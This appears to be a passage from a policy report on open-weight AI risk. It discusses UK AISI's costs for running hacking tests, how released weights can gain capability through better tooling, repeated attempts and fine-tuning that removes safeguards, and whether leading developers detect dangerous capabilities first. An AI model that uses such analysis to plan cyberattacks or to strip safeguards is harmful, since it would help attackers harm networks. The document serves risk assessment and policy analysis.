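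Few attackers need to buy 64 accelerators, though, because they can rent them by the hour or pay a hosting company that already runs the model. These companies can receive takedown requests, but many companies in different countries can host the same public weights, and an attacker can choose the least attentive one. The hardware requirement therefore protects best against people who want to run the largest models in complete privacy.

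AISI estimated what its hacking tests cost at the developers' advertised prices:

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

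With $10,000, an attacker could pay for 117 full runs of Opus, 217 of GLM-5.2 or about 8,400 of DeepSeek V4-Pro. But V4-Pro got less far through the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model that was seven months older, so its runs are not equivalent to the others. The comparison is fairer on tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, and on those V4-Pro was still about 45 times cheaper.

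These prices cover only the use of the models, so they exclude the attacker's labour and the cost of getting into a real network. UK AISI also ran the open models through companies other than their developers, so its actual bills may have differed. Even so, running costs of this size would not stop most criminals. For the models AISI tested, skill and opportunity are probably greater obstacles than money.

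### Weights that improve after release

A developer tests a model with the tools available at the time, but people keep using published weights as tools improve. Someone may later write better software for letting the model run programs, keep notes and check its own work, which would make the overall system more capable without any change to the weights.

Reasoning at length before answering raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 41 to 50 on the index that MIRI used. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success, so a low success rate per attempt can understate the danger. If Kimi K3 really completes the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success. Ten trials are too few to establish the true rate, however, and a real company might notice the failed attempts, whereas AISI's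 simulated network had no active defenders.

Further training changes the weights themselves. Zhang warns that fine-tuning can introduce harmful capabilities the published model lacked, as well as remove safeguards. A group with a collection of working exploits could train an open model on them, and distillation from a newer model could add skills that nobody had when the weights came out. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

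The longer the delay between testing and release, the more the test results will understate what people can do with the model. Suppose a developer tests a model in January and locks the weights for a year. The people who open the file will have another year's improvements in tools, so they can build a stronger system than the one the developer tested. The developer could repeat the tests with the newest tools just before release, but a time-lock puzzle would still open regardless of the results.

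### Whether leaders still see dangers first

Falling costs also help the leading companies. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown describe an access effect, in which more actors can afford a given level of capability over time. They also describe a performance effect, in which each actor gets more capability for its money, so the biggest spenders can keep reaching new levels first.

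In the earlier example, the leader has $100 million, the follower has $10 million, and the cost of a given capability falls sixfold a year. After 1.3 years the follower can train the leader's old model, but by then the leader's $100 million buys what would have cost $1 billion at the start, still ten times what the follower can buy. Pilz and colleagues concluded that large developers would tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, and so should look for these capabilities and share what they find while governments prepare for them to spread.

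The time between the leader's discovery and the follower's arrival is again the catch-up time. Faster progress shortens it without changing who leads. A tenfold lead gives 25 months of warning if g is 3, and less than seven months if g is 60.

Some evidence suggests that efficiency gains favour the leaders even more than this. Epoch's article describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer needed 6 times less computation in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. Such an improvement most benefits developers who can afford the largest runs. The experiments were very small by today's standards, so the pattern may not hold for frontier models.

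The events of 2026 mostly fit the prediction. Closed models from the largest companies made the jump in hacking ability in April. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, the best open model still could not take full control of a target in any of the 41 exploit tests. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model at the time, Fable 5, scored nine points higher on the same index.

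The warning is useful only if the leading developer shares it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities on the day it gave defenders access. Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins about four months after they happened, which is as long as the average open-weight lag Epoch measured. A developer of open models could have reached the same level of ability before the public knew to prepare.

There may also be no warning if a new technique suddenly improves models that are already public, as Toner feared. The largest developers would then learn of the capability when everyone else does.
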